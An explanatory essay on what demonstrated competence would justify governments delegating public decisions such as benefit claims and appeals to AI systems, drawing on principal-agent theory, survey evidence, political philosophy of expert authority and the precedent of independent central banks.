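# What demonstrated competence would justify delegating public decisions to AI systems

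## Delegating a public decision and the tests proposed for it

Public bodies make a very large number of decisions about individual people, such as who receives a benefit, who owes more tax and who waits for trial in jail. Delegation means giving another person, body or system the power to make such a decision while keeping the right to revoke that power. Legislatures delegate most of this work to agencies and courts, which pass much of it on to their staff. In recent decades many agencies have also adopted software that scores cases, recommends outcomes or decides cases outright. Current AI systems can read a whole case file and draft a ruling. Whether a government can rightly leave a decision to such a system depends partly on how well the system decides. It is much less clear how to establish that, what to compare the system with, and whether deciding well is enough.

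The question already arises in areas such as welfare. The British Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. The department says staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). South Africa's social security agency relied on an automated vetting system to identify who was eligible for a relief grant it launched in May 2020. The High Court found the system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

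### One claim, decided in three ways

Suppose a delivery driver loses most of his shifts and claims a benefit for people on low incomes. An official or an AI system has to decide which months of his varying earnings count, whether his documents are complete and whether his income is below the limit.

An official can do all of this alone. This is already delegation, because the agency has given a trained employee the power to find the facts and apply the rule. The official can phone the driver about a missing payslip and explain the result to him afterwards.

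With decision support, a system advises and an official decides. Nevada is introducing this arrangement for unemployment benefit appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A state employee acting as referee still holds the hearing. A Google-run tool then reviews the evidence and the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign. Officials say the tool could do in five minutes what otherwise takes between ten minutes and several hours. Checking the draft can add 10 to 30 minutes, so the tool would save time on long cases but might make simple appeals slower.

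Nevada has not formally delegated any decisions to the tool, but the tool selects the facts and the law that go into the draft. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. A referee who signs a draft has formal authority but may have little real authority if the draft has already settled which facts count.

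Full automation means that the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. For example, a driver submits documents to support a claim, and the system compares them with government databases and grants or refuses the claim. An official sees the file only if the driver complains. The agency has delegated finding the facts, applying the rule and, wherever the rule is vague, deciding what it means.

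*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) distinguishes both support and full automation from an arrangement between them, in which the system's output is a default that stands unless a person overrides it. How much a default delegates depends on the office using it. If the staff have no time to override anything, the decisions are in effect fully automated.

### Principals, agents and two kinds of reversal

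Economists and political scientists analyse arrangements like these with principal-agent theory. The principal delegates, and the agent decides on the principal's behalf. Public decisions usually involve a chain of such relationships, in which voters delegate to a legislature, the legislature to a benefits agency, and the agency to an official or a system. A principal delegates because it lacks the time or skill to do the job itself, and for the same reason it has trouble checking the work.

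Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, extend principal-agent theory to AI. The standard model assumes that an agent has its own interests, which an AI system need not have. But they argue that skewed training data or a badly specified goal can make its decisions diverge from what the agency wants in much the same way. The agency may also have less bargaining power than the model assumes, because it often depends on an outside vendor. A principal also faces a dilemma between competence and control. It wants a capable agent, but an agent far more capable than its principal is hard to monitor and overrule. So a system can build up an excellent track record (past decisions checked for quality against a stated standard) while the agency becomes less able to judge its next decision.

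Wuttke and colleagues organise the resulting problems under three terms. Assessability is whether the principal can find out how well the agent decides and on what grounds. If the agency can see that the system refused the driver because it counted his March earnings twice, it can correct that error and perhaps others like it, which it can't do if it sees only the word "refused". Contestability is whether an affected person can challenge a decision and have it reconsidered and corrected. Dependency is the loss of the staff and skill needed to take a delegated task back.

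Dependency bears on reversibility, which includes both whether the agency can undo a single decision and whether it can withdraw the delegation and return the work to officials. An agency might repay every wrongly refused claimant and still be unable to stop using the system, because it dismissed the people who knew how to assess claims. Even if it can switch the system off, it may be unable to repair the harm done by earlier refusals. It can pay the driver the money it wrongly withheld, for example, but it cannot give him back a flat he lost in the meantime.

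*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) extends the worry about withdrawal to later generations. A benefits system built deep into public infrastructure can constrain them even though they took no part in choosing it, and they cannot easily remove it.

### The tests

Proposals for what a government should establish before it delegates come from law, policy advice and political science, and they overlap a good deal. The main ones are:

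- Clear goals. Coglianese and Lai require that an agency can define a good outcome precisely, including how much accuracy it would give up for, say, more proportionate results across racial groups.
- Adequate data. They also require enough relevant cases, drawn from conditions like those in which the system will work.
- Performance at least equal to the baseline, meaning the performance of the people or procedure that the system would replace. In Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the standard is stricter than parity: a demonstrable improvement.
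- An agency fit to run the system. Srinivasan and Laird (2025), in *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, ask for in-house talent, governance processes and a risk assessment.
- Assessability, reversibility of the delegation, and contestability. These come from Wuttke and colleagues, who present them as tensions in any delegation to AI. Reading them as tests is a small step, since each identifies something a principal needs in order to stay in control.

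In the first two items, Coglianese and Lai had in mind machine learning that an agency trains on large numbers of past cases towards a mathematically defined objective. A newer tool that reads a hearing file and writes a ruling may need neither a formula from the agency nor an archive of its cases to learn from. The requirements still apply when the agency tests the tool, because it has to define a correct ruling and needs a set of past cases with answers it trusts.

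Coglianese and Lai's argument centres on comparing algorithms with the human decision-making they would replace. They answer critics who call algorithms opaque, biased and unaccountable by arguing that human decision-making is often all three. Decisions on American disability benefits, for example, differ markedly from one official to another. Their essay for a general audience, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), concludes that administrators need not guarantee a perfect system, only compare it side by side with the existing process. This seems right as far as it goes, since having a person make the decision does not help a driver who waits two months for an erratic one.

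But Coglianese and Lai acknowledge that "better" has several dimensions: accuracy, speed, cost and consistency, the effects on the people directly concerned, and the effects on everyone else. A system may do well on some and badly on others. They would let a postal service accept a few more sorting errors in exchange for much lower costs, but would not make the same trade in identifying safety risks on an offshore oil rig. A benefit claim falls somewhere between the two, and where depends on the type of error. Srinivasan and Laird recount how California's employment agency bought a system to detect fraudulent claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. Counting only the frauds it caught would not have shown that it led to the invalidation of 1.1 million claims, more than half of them legitimate.

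Srinivasan and Laird would also have agencies compare an AI system with both current practice and other possible remedies, such as a simple rule that flags odd entries, better software for the existing staff, or fraud prevention in place of detection. An AI system might outperform an understaffed office and still be a worse choice than a cheaper fix. They are more pessimistic about prediction than Coglianese and Lai. They describe AI as ineffective at forecasting social outcomes such as reoffending, while Coglianese and Lai cite research projecting large gains from algorithms in bail decisions. Part of this disagreement may be about the baseline, since a forecast can be poor in absolute terms and still be better than a judge's.

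The tests in the first four items mostly support output legitimacy, a claim to rule based on good results. Assessability and contestability belong more to procedural legitimacy, which is based on how decisions are made and who takes part. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good results cannot substitute for procedure. Social media platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, yet the public still came to question why a few companies should set the rules. Abiri proposes that institutions people already recognise should write the rules, that the reasons should be ones ordinary people can follow, and that anyone affected should have a credible second look at the decision. Because Abiri defines legitimacy by what the governed believe, the argument gives reason to expect resistance to a competent but unexplained system, without proving that the resistance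 would be justified.

Calo and Citron point out in *The Automated Administrative State* that American agencies hold enormous delegated power because of faith in their expertise. An agency weakens the case for its own power when it hands its judgments to software it cannot explain.

### How people react to the benefits and the risks

Wuttke and colleagues tested these ideas in an experiment. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through the online panel Prolific and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of how a government might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail. For each description, the researchers randomly assigned one of five versions.

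In the first version, human officials did the work, slowly and with some inconsistency. The second described an AI system and only its benefits. In the welfare vignette, the system made decisions within days where officials had needed weeks, applied the same criteria to everyone, and lowered costs. The other three versions repeated those benefits, and each added a paragraph about one risk. In the dependency version, the agency had laid off so many officials that the rest could barely correct the system's errors. In the contestability version, overworked staff approved the system's decisions without real review, and appeals went first to the AI. In the assessability version, nobody, including the agency, knew which criteria the system used.

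After each vignette people rated their agreement with two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control over important decisions, on scales from 1 to 7. The average results across the three subjects were:

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
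| AI, benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point. It also raised the sense of lost control, even though the text mentioned no risk. When the text did mention a risk, trust fell below the level for human officials and the sense of lost control rose by more than a full point. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. Which risk they read about made little difference.

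The effects behind these averages varied by subject. For welfare alone, the dependency and contestability paragraphs lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, too little to distinguish reliably from no change, though the sense of lost control still rose strongly, by 1.14 to 1.34 points. People may already trust the benefits system so little (2.97 under human officials, the lowest of the three subjects) that bad news about it lowers their trust less.

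Wuttke and colleagues interpret the findings as a warning of "failure by success". An AI system works well on routine tasks and trust in it rises, so the government extends its use and lets the old staff go. Over time people learn more about how the system works, and find that they cannot tell why it decided as it did, effectively challenge it or return to the previous arrangement. In this account the early gains are real, and they lead the government into the later loss of control. The sequence is plausible and fits the dilemma between competence and control, but the experiment did not observe it. It compared different people's reactions to different texts within a survey that took a median of six and a half minutes, so it could not track how anyone's opinion developed over years.

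The researchers note that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the sample, though stratified by age, sex and political affiliation, was not drawn at random from the population. The risk paragraphs also use strong language, such as "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", to describe agencies that have already failed. No version described human officials whom nobody could challenge, so some of the effect may come from reading about a bad agency of any kind. Nor did any version describe an AI system that gives clear reasons and allows a quick appeal to a human, so the results don't show whether passing these tests would restore the sense of control. Finally, the survey measures how people feel about a delegation, which may not match how well the system decides.

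People may also react differently to experiencing a decision than to reading about one. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026) reports a study in which 43 people used a simulated self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and to apply for social housing. The decision came from AI alone, from AI under human supervision, or from a person with AI advice. Questionnaire responses did not differ significantly between the three groups, but with roughly 14 people in each, only a large difference would have been detectable, so this is weak evidence that none exists. The interviews were more informative. Participants wanted human involvement to be substantive, and they wanted a conversation before the decision, so that someone would hear their circumstances, as well as a route of appeal after it. Contestability as Wuttke and colleagues define it does not cover that earlier conversation,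 because it begins only after the decision is issued.

### Decisions that some would never delegate

All of the tests assume that an AI system could in principle qualify to make the decision by passing them. Engin and colleagues reject that assumption for some government decisions. They argue that no level of capability is enough to justify delegating decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgment that nobody can specify in advance. They call these decisions a "non-delegable core".

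They concede that an AI system may well be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. Their objection is that the system cannot answer for its decisions. A log can record why it refused a claim, but nobody can dismiss or punish it, so they argue that a person who can bear responsibility must take part in making the decision. They do not think supervision from a distance is enough. They also reject relying on rules that people wrote beforehand, because the decisions in the core are the ones such rules do not settle.

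It is uncertain how much this excludes. Engin and colleagues give a single welfare determination as a typical example but leave the exact boundary in welfare to later work. Their point about rules running out is strong when a claim depends on judgment, such as whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple. It is much weaker in the delivery driver's case if the regulations state exactly which months count. One could also argue that a minister who answers for the whole system, and can lose office over it, provides enough accountability without taking part in each claim. Engin and colleagues would disagree, and the dispute goes back to an older one about whether knowing better gives a person or machine the right to decide.

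### Four questions for each case

Whichever side is right about the core, judging any actual delegation requires knowing what competence the system demonstrated and against which baseline, who could challenge its decisions, and whether the government could undo individual decisions or the delegation as a whole.

The contract for Nevada's appeals tool requires a 90 percent success rate, which means that state workers judge nine in ten of its rulings to be correct. The agency has been testing the tool on old appeals, which gives the state evidence of its competence on real cases. In those tests it sometimes cited the wrong law or failed to draw on all the documents, but the agency's director says the agency has fixed these faults. To know whether 90 percent is better or worse than the referees, the state would also need to know how often one referee would endorse another's ruling, and that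 baseline is harder to find. Because staff judge the rulings, the test can show that the tool agrees with them but not that it is more accurate than they are.

A claimant cannot opt out of the AI-driven process, but a referee has to approve the ruling and the dispute can go on to court. If Nevada wrongly refuses someone, it can still pay them later. It can also withdraw the delegation, because the referees remain in their posts and hold every hearing. State senator Skip Daly doubts that this will last: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Tests on old appeals cannot settle that doubt, because they measure the tool's skill and not how the referees' own skill changes after some years of signing its drafts.

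## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Suppose further tests showed that Nevada's tool decides appeals more accurately than the referees do. The state would then have a reason to rely on it. Whether greater accuracy would entitle the tool, or anyone, to decide is a separate question. Philosophers have long argued about it for human experts, and the argument in the experts' favour runs roughly like this:

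1. Some people, bodies or systems make better public decisions than others.
2. A government owes the public the best decisions available.
3. Where a government owes the public the best decisions, the power to decide should go to whoever makes them.
4. So the better decider should decide.

The critics think competence has some value, but they disagree about which premise fails. This matters because some of their objections apply only to handing over a whole government, while others also apply to handing over a single benefits office.

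### The case for the better decider

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a modern version in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King*, an excerpt from a draft of his book *Against Democracy*. Brennan calls a political system an epistocracy to the extent that it formally distributes power according to competence and the good faith to use it. A country could restrict the vote to people it judges competent, give better-informed citizens extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed, or let a body of experts veto laws passed by an elected parliament. None of these requires a philosopher-king, whom Brennan thinks nobody could find or train. He argues that the choice between democracy and epistocracy depends only on which would work better in practice, flaws included. He thinks some form of epistocracy probably would, but concedes that the evidence is insufficient because nobody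 has tried the most promising forms.

Brennan does not accept premise 3 as it stands. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but that gives her no right to force a diet on him. He replaces the premise with an "anti-authority tenet" that is weaker and easier to accept: people's incompetence or unreasonableness about politics justifies denying them power over others or reducing the power they have. If a careless referee wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant can fairly complain that the state left that referee in charge. But the complaint does not settle who should take over, so the tenet could justify removing a bad decision-maker without giving a better one any right to the job.

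### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority's role is to help people do what they already have reason to do. Its main condition is the normal justification thesis. As Placani (2021) puts it in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, an authority is legitimate only if its subject would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway by intending to be guided by its directives than by following those reasons directly.

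A man might come home from hospital with four medicines, two of which are dangerous if he takes them close together. He has a reason to keep those two apart whether or not anyone tells him to. If he would work out a safe timetable from the leaflets 80 times in 100, and his pharmacist would give him a safe one 98 times in 100, then he conforms better to that reason by following her, so she satisfies the thesis on this matter.

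Raz adds that an authority's directive should replace the subject's own weighing of the reasons, and we can see why from the same numbers. If the man followed the pharmacist only when he agreed with her, he would be acting on his own judgment every time and would be back at 80. He could beat 98 only if he could identify her bad timetables, in which case he would have little need for her.

He usually can't check the timetable, but he can find out how she has done in the past. This is why a track record matters so much on Raz's view. Placani stresses that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and past results are among the few things that someone without the skill can assess. Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz does not require people to understand an authority's reasoning. An AI system that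 nobody can fully explain could therefore qualify in principle, if people can verify its record.

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that following an expert helps only people who can identify the expert reliably enough. If impostors always gave unsafe timetables, the man would need to find the real pharmacist about 82 times in 100 to match the 80 safe timetables he can manage alone, since 0.82 × 0.98 is roughly 0.80. Impostors are sometimes right, so the actual figure is lower.

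Viehoff explains why a track record is persuasive for some skills and not for others. People who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. Patients who disagree about medicine can agree that one doctor cures more people than another. Moral judgment is different, because a person can judge someone else's past moral decisions only by his own considered view of the same questions. People with different moral outlooks will therefore identify different experts, and no single expert will gain authority over most of a country.

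Public decisions also include both questions that later evidence can settle and questions that it can't. An agency can learn from later evidence whether a system was right that a payslip was forged. If the system has to weigh a family's need for a larger flat against the needs of others on the waiting list, later evidence may show what happened to the families, but not whether the system struck the right balance. A good record of detecting forged payslips is therefore no evidence that the system can weigh families' needs well.

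Raz himself limits when competence can justify authority. Under his independence condition, an authority is legitimate only on matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without the authority's help. Viehoff mentions romantic choices as a case where deciding for oneself can matter more than deciding correctly. The pharmacist's patient may leave the timetable to her and still insist on deciding for himself whether to continue a treatment that exhausts him, even if she could predict his later regrets better than he can.

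Placani objects that people may have no way to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves, so they may be unable to tell whether an authority meets the condition. The comparison is harder for a whole population, because some people want to settle a question themselves and others just want it settled well. The condition is still useful because some cases are clear, since hardly anyone minds who adds up a column of earnings, but many people care a great deal who decides what counts as a family.

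Some critics also doubt that the service conception explains political authority at all. Raz discusses the criticism that it overlooks a special bond between rulers and the ruled, which might come from consent or from membership of a community. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. If he is right, an AI system could satisfy the normal justification thesis for every citizen and still lack something that an elected parliament has.

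### Whether anyone is good enough at governing

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) denies premise 1 for governing as a whole. He argues against guardianship, Plato's idea that a people should hand its government to experts devoted to the general good. Dahl grants that almost everyone relies on experts in matters of life and death, but he argues that nearly every important policy also involves a choice between ends. Preserving a wilderness may put miners out of work, and benefits for the old may burden the young. Evidence can show what would be lost under each option, but not how much of one good to give up for another. People who agree on an end, such as looking after the jobless, still disagree about how to achieve it, and Dahl doubts that any group has the knowledge to give them definite answers.

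Guardians would also have to resist the temptations of power, and Dahl thinks history shows that they would become despots within a few years or generations. It is also unclear who would choose the first guardians or dismiss the bad ones.

Dahl denies only that anyone is so clearly better qualified that they should have complete and final authority over the state. Defenders of competence can answer that this standard is too demanding. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, argues against Dahl that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. This is surely true, but Dahl's conclusion is compatible with large differences in skill. Most of Brennan's proposals avoid Dahl's objection by spreading power among many voters.

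An AI system poses a stronger challenge to Dahl's argument. Rost points out that a superintelligent system might appear to have the knowledge that Dahl thought no group of humans could have. It might also lack ambition and greed, the motives behind most of Dahl's historical evidence, but the company that supplies the system and the officials who set its goals may well have both. Even with better predictions, someone would still have to choose between ends. If a superior mind could judge values as well as facts better than people do, the public would have trouble finding out because, as Viehoff argues, people would have to assess its moral record by their own moral views.

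### From knowing to ruling

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which these are, but he rejects premise 3. He calls the inference from superior knowledge to a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may operate mainly because the patient has consented, and most people have never consented to their government. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require people to do things by commanding them. An expert's knowledge of what people should do does not show that the expert's command creates a duty to do it. Abiri makes the same point about AI, arguing that anyone who treats a system as legitimate just because it is well aligned "mistakes performance for authorization".

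Estlund replaces the premise with a requirement that authority have a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others, but many mistaken views remain qualified. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing them.

Estlund applies the requirement to educated voters in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. Suppose researchers find that educated people make better political choices, even after controlling for race, class, gender and religion. A reasonable citizen could still suspect that educated people tend to share some other trait that distorts their judgment and that nobody has thought to control for. This suspicion blocks the claim to authority even if it is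 wrong. A similar doubt arises when auditors check a benefits system for every bias they know of and find none.

Caplan replied on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer to who should be boss than "because there are more of us". He also thought that general acceptability came very close to a circular defence of democracy. The comparison with majorities is partly unfair to Estlund, who does not justify democracy by numbers, or even by fairness alone. He notes that a coin toss is perfectly fair but that nobody would accept it in place of an election, so part of democracy's value must lie in some tendency to decide well.

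The charge of circularity is harder to answer. Estlund does not fully specify what disqualifies a point of view, and the argument's results depend heavily on those criteria. Viehoff reports that other critics doubt whether anyone can separate qualified from disqualified points of view in a principled way, or whether the requirement rules out every form of epistocracy. Viehoff therefore bases his own case against rule by experts on the difficulty of identifying them, which does not depend on such criteria.

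### What else a government owes people

Premise 2 can fail by leaving things out. According to Rost, the philosopher Thomas Christiano grounds democratic authority in public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A system might give every claimant's interests equal weight and still fail this test if claimants couldn't see that it did. Those who judge institutions by their results can reply that officials often fail it too. If two referees would treat the same claim differently, neither claimant can see equal treatment in the outcome, and a consistent system with published results might come closer to meeting the test. I find this reply persuasive for routine decisions, though it makes publishing the results a condition of using the system.

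Philip Pettit, whose theory Rost also summarises, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another by having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with him, even if he never uses it. The traditional example is the slave of a kind master, who may live comfortably for years, but only because the master allows it. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent AI governor with a good record would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest or direct what it did.

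Instrumentalists answer that a power nobody ever misuses harms nobody, and that people should worry about how likely misuse is. This requires estimating that likelihood, which is hard for new powers. A stronger reply is that officials dominate people too. A caseworker with wide discretion can make a claimant's life miserable on a whim, and a system that applies published rules could leave less room for that. But the power may have moved to whoever can change the rules or the software.

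The political theorist Cristina Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, objects to what she calls blind deference, and she distinguishes three senses of the term:

- Deference is politically blind when a person has no reason to expect the agent's decisions to match those she would make herself if she thought the matter through with the relevant information.
- It is reflectively blind when she has no reason at all for choosing that agent.
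- It is informationally blind when she knows nothing about the subject.

Lafont objects to political blindness, not to delegation as such or to relying on people who know more. A good track record does not remove this blindness, since a person can have excellent grounds for thinking an agent competent and still have no idea whether it shares her values. Neither does being able to withdraw the power. Lafont argues that citizens who authorised a dictator to make all their political decisions would not be governing themselves merely because they could later change their minds.

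An instrumentalist will ask why anyone should want public decisions to match the ones she would make if hers would be worse. Lafont answers that political decisions coerce people who have an equal right to take part in making the law, so those who impose a policy owe the others a justification that addresses their actual views, one that could lead them to accept the policy and not merely obey it. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, Christiano's review of her book, objects that people disagree in good faith about principles and values, and that many know little about politics. In a divided country, any decision will differ from what many informed citizens would have chosen. Lafont can allow for this, because she asks only that citizens have equal opportunities to influence what the government decides and some reason to expect its decisions to align with their own views. Her demand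 is therefore less strict than it first appears, but it still excludes a system whose only credential is that it scores well on a standard the public had no part in setting.

### A narrow delegation by a legislature

Most of these objections are to rule by experts. A legislature does something much more modest when it lets a system check earnings against a statutory limit and keeps the power to cancel the arrangement. Legislatures already delegate more than this to central banks and regulators, partly for economic reasons.

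Viehoff distinguishes two roles for expertise. It might be the reason people have to obey someone, or it might be a reason to appoint that person to an office whose authority comes from elsewhere. A judge's rulings, for example, bind because of the court's place in the legal system. If the state mistakenly appoints the second-best candidate, her rulings still bind, and the better candidate's would not. Viehoff denies that expertise alone gives anyone political authority, but sees nothing wrong with voters or designers of institutions considering it when they fill offices.

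On this model, an AI system's ruling on a benefit claim would bind the claimant because a statute gave the agency the power to decide and allowed it to use the system. The legislature would have chosen the system for its accuracy. This answers Estlund's question without committing the expert/boss fallacy. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that there can be legitimate bosses, and that he objects to "because I know best" as the reason for their authority.

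Dahl also leaves room for delegating "certain subordinate decisions" to experts, which he distinguishes from giving up final control over major ones. He compares this with a patient who relies on a doctor's diagnosis but decides for himself whether to have the treatment. Viehoff gives a public example in a footnote. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of infectious disease, and obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to fulfil it, the scientist may have authority over them on that matter. The scientist needs to know about infection but doesn't need to be a moral expert, because the citizens have already chosen the goal.

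This protects a delegation only to the extent that the legislature has made the decisions itself. If a law lists which months of earnings count, the system has little to settle beyond the facts. But a system told to house "the most deserving" families has to choose between goals, and the objections of Dahl and Viehoff apply to that choice even if the delegation is small and easy to revoke. Many statutes fall between these cases, combining precise limits with vague words like "reasonable".

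The theories of Christiano, Pettit and Lafont also apply to narrow delegations, but mostly by setting conditions on them. Pettit's theory requires control that people can actually use, so a legal power to cancel the contract is of little use if no one is left who can do the work. Christiano's theory requires that claimants be able to see that the system treats them as equals. Lafont's theory is the most demanding, because a right of revocation does nothing by itself to satisfy it. A statute that sets out the criteria in public, after open debate, would give citizens some reason to expect decisions they could endorse. They might also have reason to expect this if ordinary citizens, given the same files and time to discuss them, reached much the same results as the system in a test. A test against the agency's own past decisions would give them less reason, because it would measure agreement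 with the agency.

Even narrow delegations add up. A legislature that hands over one modest task after another may end up with little left to decide, although no single step looked like rule by experts. The effects of individual decisions can add up too. Engin and colleagues describe how a welfare system might make thousands of decisions, each open to appeal, and still steadily disadvantage one group. No individual appeal would reveal the pattern, so someone has to examine the decisions together and have the power to correct them.

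### Decisions that no competence would open

Engin and colleagues also deny premise 3 outright for decisions in their non-delegable core, such as those involving fundamental rights or coercion. Their case depends on who answers for a decision, so they leave open whether AI can judge as well as people. They contrast this with the view of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. His objection would weaken if systems came to show good judgment. Engin and colleagues also argue that adding a second AI system to review the first does not help, because it lengthens the chain of authorisation without ending it in a person.

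They also identify a paradox, close to the dilemma between competence and control: the better a system performs, the greater the pressure to defer to it. I think the strongest reply to them starts from this paradox. Suppose a system is much more accurate than the official who has to take part in the decision. If she always follows it, her involvement is a formality. If she departs from it whenever she disagrees, she is like the patient who overrules his pharmacist, and the decisions get worse unless she can tell which of the system's answers are wrong. The added errors harm the people the requirement is meant to protect. If officials would wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 claims and the system would wrongly refuse 40, keeping the decision with officials means that 60 more people are wrongly denied benefits. Those people would have someone to hold responsible, but many of them would presumably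 prefer the money.

Engin and colleagues concede that a state also fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes, but they argue that better results don't settle who is accountable for them. This has some force, because officials who expect to answer for harm have a reason to look for errors that no test has measured. But a government can create some of that pressure without involving a person in every decision. It can accept liability for the system's mistakes, pay compensation promptly, and give a named official the duty to suspend the system when errors mount. These measures still can't provide someone who considered the particular case and can explain the reasons for their decision to the person affected.

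The case for requiring a person to decide is probably stronger for some coercive decisions than for others. Coercion alone is a very broad criterion, since the state ultimately enforces even a small tax bill by force, and a court can correct a mistaken bill. The case is much stronger when the state takes a child from its parents, because a later correction cannot return the years they lost, and because people disagree about what a good decision would have been. That disagreement also makes it hard to establish that an AI system decides such cases better than a person.

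## Independent central banks and expert agencies

Setting interest rates is probably the most important decision that democracies routinely leave to unelected experts. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which slows spending and in time brings inflation down, but also puts some people out of work. Finance ministers in many countries once made this decision, and by the end of the 1990s most rich democracies had handed it to independent central banks. The main economic argument for their independence is about keeping promises, and it would hold even if central bankers were no more skilled than ministers. The change is therefore a weaker precedent than it seems for leaving decisions to whoever makes them best, including perhaps AI systems.

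### Why governments tied their own hands

A government can sincerely promise low inflation and still have a reason to break the promise later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983). In the usual textbook version, the government tries to minimise a loss:

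L = (π − π*)² + λ(y − ȳ − k)²

Here π is inflation and π* is the target. Output is y, and ȳ is the level the economy can sustain. The government would like output to be higher than that by an amount k, perhaps because taxes keep employment lower than it wants. The weight λ measures how much it cares about output compared with inflation. Output depends on whether inflation surprises people:

y = ȳ + a(π − πᵉ)

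Workers and firms agree wages based on the inflation they expect, πᵉ. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire and produce more. The number a measures how strongly output responds.

The order of events matters. People form their expectations first, and the government chooses inflation afterwards, taking those expectations as given. Substituting the second equation into the first and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives its best choice:

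(π − π*) + λa[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

But people understand the government's incentives, so on average they expect the inflation it will actually choose. Setting πᵉ equal to π removes the surprise, which leaves:

π = π* + λak

Inflation ends up λak above target, and output is still only ȳ. Economists call the excess the inflation bias.

Suppose the target is 2 percent, λ is 0.5, a is 1 and k is 2. The bias is then 0.5 × 1 × 2, or one percentage point, so inflation is 3 percent. The government's loss is 3, but it would be 2 if everyone expected 2 percent and the government delivered it. A promise of 2 percent wouldn't achieve this, because if people believed it, the government's best choice would be inflation of about 2.67 percent, which would raise output for a while and cut the loss to 1.33. Workers who foresee this ask for higher wages from the start. The government stops gaining from surprising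 them only when they expect 3 percent.

As a remedy, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) appointing a central banker who cares less about output than the public does and letting that person decide. A banker whose λ is 0.2 would have a bias of only 0.4 points. A banker who cared nothing about output would have no bias, but would also do nothing to soften a recession. The table keeps a at 1 and k at 2, and adds a shock that would lower output by 3 percent if the bank did not respond.

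| Banker's weight on output (λ) | Inflation above target in an ordinary year | Fall in output after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as the public) | 1.0 points | 2.0 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.4 points | 2.5 percent |
| 0 | 0 points | 3.0 percent |

Rogoff therefore concluded that the best banker is more averse to inflation than the public, but not infinitely so.

Nobody in this model knows more than anyone else. A brilliant finance minister with a λ of 0.5 would produce the same bias as a mediocre one, and Rogoff's banker reduces it by having different priorities and being independent of the minister. The case for delegating interest rates therefore rests on commitment, and success there is weak evidence that governments should delegate other decisions to whoever is most competent. An AI system with a low λ in its objective could also reduce the bias, even if it forecast no better than the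 ministry, but only if the ministry could not change λ after people had agreed their wages.

The problem is much older than the model. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) is a Supreme Court ruling on the president's power to dismiss a governor of the US Federal Reserve. In it, Chief Justice John Roberts recounts how Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless. Roberts writes that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by placing the power to create money elsewhere.

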